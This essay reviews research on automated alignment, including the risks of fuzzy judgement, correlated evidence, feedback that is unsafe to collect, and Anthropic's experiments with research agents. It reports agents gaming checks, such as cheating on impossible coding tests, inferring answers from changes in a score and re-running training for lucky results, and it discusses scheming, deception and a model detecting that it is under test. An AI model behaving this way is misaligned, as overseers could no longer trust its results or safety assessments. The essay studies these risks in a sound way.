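Even research that looks empirical can depend on judgements that nobody can check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated alignment research could therefore convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Their argument doesn't require the AIs doing the research to be scheming, that is, secretly and strategically pursuing their own goals.

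Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. People and Agent 0 study Agent 1, then people and Agent 1 study Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that agent and uses it in the next round.

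Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Alignment research involves many of these because researchers cannot safely put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, and then judge how much they can infer from these about the system's behaviour elsewhere.

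Another problem is that errors can go undetected. If people train agents on their own flawed judgements, the agents will make mistakes that the same people are likely to miss on review. Training also rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers do not notice. Agents will also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test.

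Bowkis and colleagues point to errors that current models make. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time. Many such errors are fairly easy to catch today, but they could become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify and produce more of it than people have time to read.

The last step is combining the evidence, which can go wrong even if every individual result is correct. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new agent is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds that the agent is safe become 1,024 to 1 (2<sup>10</sup>), which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if all ten depend so heavily on one shared assumption that they provide no more evidence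 than a single paper, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming is 33%.

Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same training. Some of the connections between papers may be impossible to see in advance. A developer could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to pick the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

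Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgement, which later work often corrects. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. This error put nobody in danger, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an agent is safe might deploy it and cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the mistake.

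### Two possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for tasks that people are bad at judging. One is to train them on related tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill to transfer. For example, an agent could practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope of learning to design better ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent could become very good at predicting their results and still design bad tests. Nobody could confirm that the skill had transferred without some way to judge the new tests.

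The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. Many of these methods divide a hard question into easier ones, but some of the easier questions still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to combine them.

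People may recognize that AI-written research is unreliable and give it less weight. A million papers might then persuade them no more than a thousand good human ones would. Much of the AI's work would be wasted, but the developer would not become overconfident. This is plausible if the people who decide on deployment are cautious. But a company racing its competitors has an incentive to accept reassuring evidence, and it would still have to guess how much to discount the papers.

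Bowkis and colleagues show how automated alignment could fail but don't estimate how likely failure is. They suggest experiments that would help to estimate this. In one, a team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find the errors with the help of AI.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

Another part of the checking problem is that some claims are unsafe to verify, as Charlie Griffin describes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Researchers often have to choose between safe feedback and direct feedback. For example, a drug researcher can learn a little from cells in a dish at no risk to anyone, or a lot from giving the drug to a patient, who may die.

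Griffin thinks capability researchers have an easier choice than alignment researchers. They may not know at first whether an idea is good, but they can eventually see whether it improves a benchmark score or a company's profits. This feedback is fairly direct and fairly safe to collect, even if the resulting system is unsafe. Alignment researchers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. They can safely ask people whether the research looks good instead, but this may reward work that only looks good.

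An alignment question can be hard to test without being fuzzy. Whether a system would seize power if it had the chance may have a clear answer, but nobody can safely give it the chance. Better judges, who would help with fuzzy questions, would not make this test safer.

Griffin concludes that automated alignment could fail even if the problem is solvable in principle, because AI might improve capabilities too fast for alignment research to keep up. This depends largely on whether alignment researchers can find tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. Anthropic has tried two kinds of automatically scored tasks.

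### Anthropic's April experiment

The first is an analogy for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. In the main task, the models had to say which of two chat replies people would prefer. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

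(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best score − weak model's score)

Here the best score is what the strong model gets when it trains on the correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% and the best score is 80%, a strong model that gets 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. Their work cost about $18,000. They made faster progress when each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

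The agents' best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, though they also say the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

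The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent, for example, changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and worked out the correct answer from the change in its score. Wen and colleagues detected such tricks and disqualified the results.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, acknowledges that the problem was unusually well suited to automation and that the agents are not general-purpose alignment scientists. It also suggests that many inexpensive experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. This is more plausible when an agent can get a score for every idea than when each idea takes years to judge.

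### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents tasks closer to the everyday work of alignment (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The agents had to train small, publicly available models to stop ten kinds of bad behavior.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
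| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not |
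| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

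Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The leading method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases, these methods also reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations conducted and scored by an AI auditor called Petri.

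For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving new agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods for each failure, so it is partly due to luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas. The comparison does show that agents can find useful methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

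Anthropic's agents cheated less often than those in many other experiments. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. In 26 of the 39, an agent repeated the same training to try to get a lucky score.

The methods may have made models worse at following instructions, an effect the checks were too weak to detect. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so the methods passed. Chance is unlikely to explain all ten falls, even though the tests shared questions and some of the starting models.

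In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This setup is closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, in which one generation helps to align the next. After about 60 hours, the early version had a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so that score was not an independent test.

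### Whether measurable success answers the objection

Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to the work Bowkis and colleagues worry about. They chose measurable failures partly so that benchmark scores, rather than a fallible person's judgment, would show whether a method worked. But people first had to decide that the benchmarks measured deception or power seeking well enough. In both experiments, people did much of the fuzzy work before the agents started.

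The hidden benchmarks and the Petri conversations are still a partial answer. If the agents had only learned to exploit the benchmarks they could see, their methods should have failed on the hidden ones. Chen and colleagues found that training against several benchmarks produced a method that worked more widely, but training against only one did not. Bowkis and colleagues argue that we cannot rely on iteration to correct alignment errors, but it evidently can correct some common failures in small models.

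The evidence is also vulnerable to shared errors, because Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, and conducted and scored the Petri conversations. If Claude models all fail to recognise the same kind of deception, every one of these checks could miss it. The rule-based benchmarks reduce this risk, but people would still need other ways to look for deception that the models miss.

Wen and colleagues suggest that progress on measurable tasks could help with fuzzy ones. If agents found a general method for training strong models with weak supervision, developers could use it to train AI to judge research that people judge badly. This would answer Bowkis and colleagues, but only if the method worked on fuzzy tasks. The method tried at production scale produced no clear improvement, even on chat preferences. A stronger test would have agents write safety assessments of models with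 flaws known only to the experimenters, then compare the reported risks with the actual ones.

### Whether alignment research will fall behind

AI could speed up alignment research and still leave it further behind capability research. Suppose that at today's pace it would take six years to build a system and six years to learn how to align it. If AI makes capability research three times as fast and alignment research one and a half times as fast, the system arrives in two years and the alignment methods in four. Developers would then have to wait two years or go ahead without them.

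Chen and colleagues think something like this is a risk. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training to test, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Researchers would need many long runs to observe such a failure and many more to test a fix. Alignment might then keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

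Carlsmith replies that trouble with evaluation slows capability research too. Capability researchers also have to interpret odd results, choose between experiments, and deal with AI that flatters them or cheats. Companies that want AI to do biology or product design face similar problems, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve them. The solutions should also help with empirical alignment research.

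The experiments with research agents support part of this reply. Agents showed poor judgement on open questions in ordinary AI research, so the weakness isn't limited to alignment. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled suggests that capability research can speed up a lot before anyone fixes the weakness. Companies may be able to put off fixing it for longer in capability research than in alignment research.

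Carlsmith sees limits to the reassurance his reply offers. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment, and AI might automate capability research well before it automates the rest of science, leaving too little time to apply lessons from other sciences to alignment. His reply also applies least to conceptual alignment research, which is harder to check than most of the work companies will pay to automate.

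A widening gap between capabilities and alignment might also be hard to notice. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and benchmarks and audits cover only failures that people have thought to look for. A company's capability index could rise by 16 points in a year, and the company might have no comparable figure to show whether alignment had kept up.
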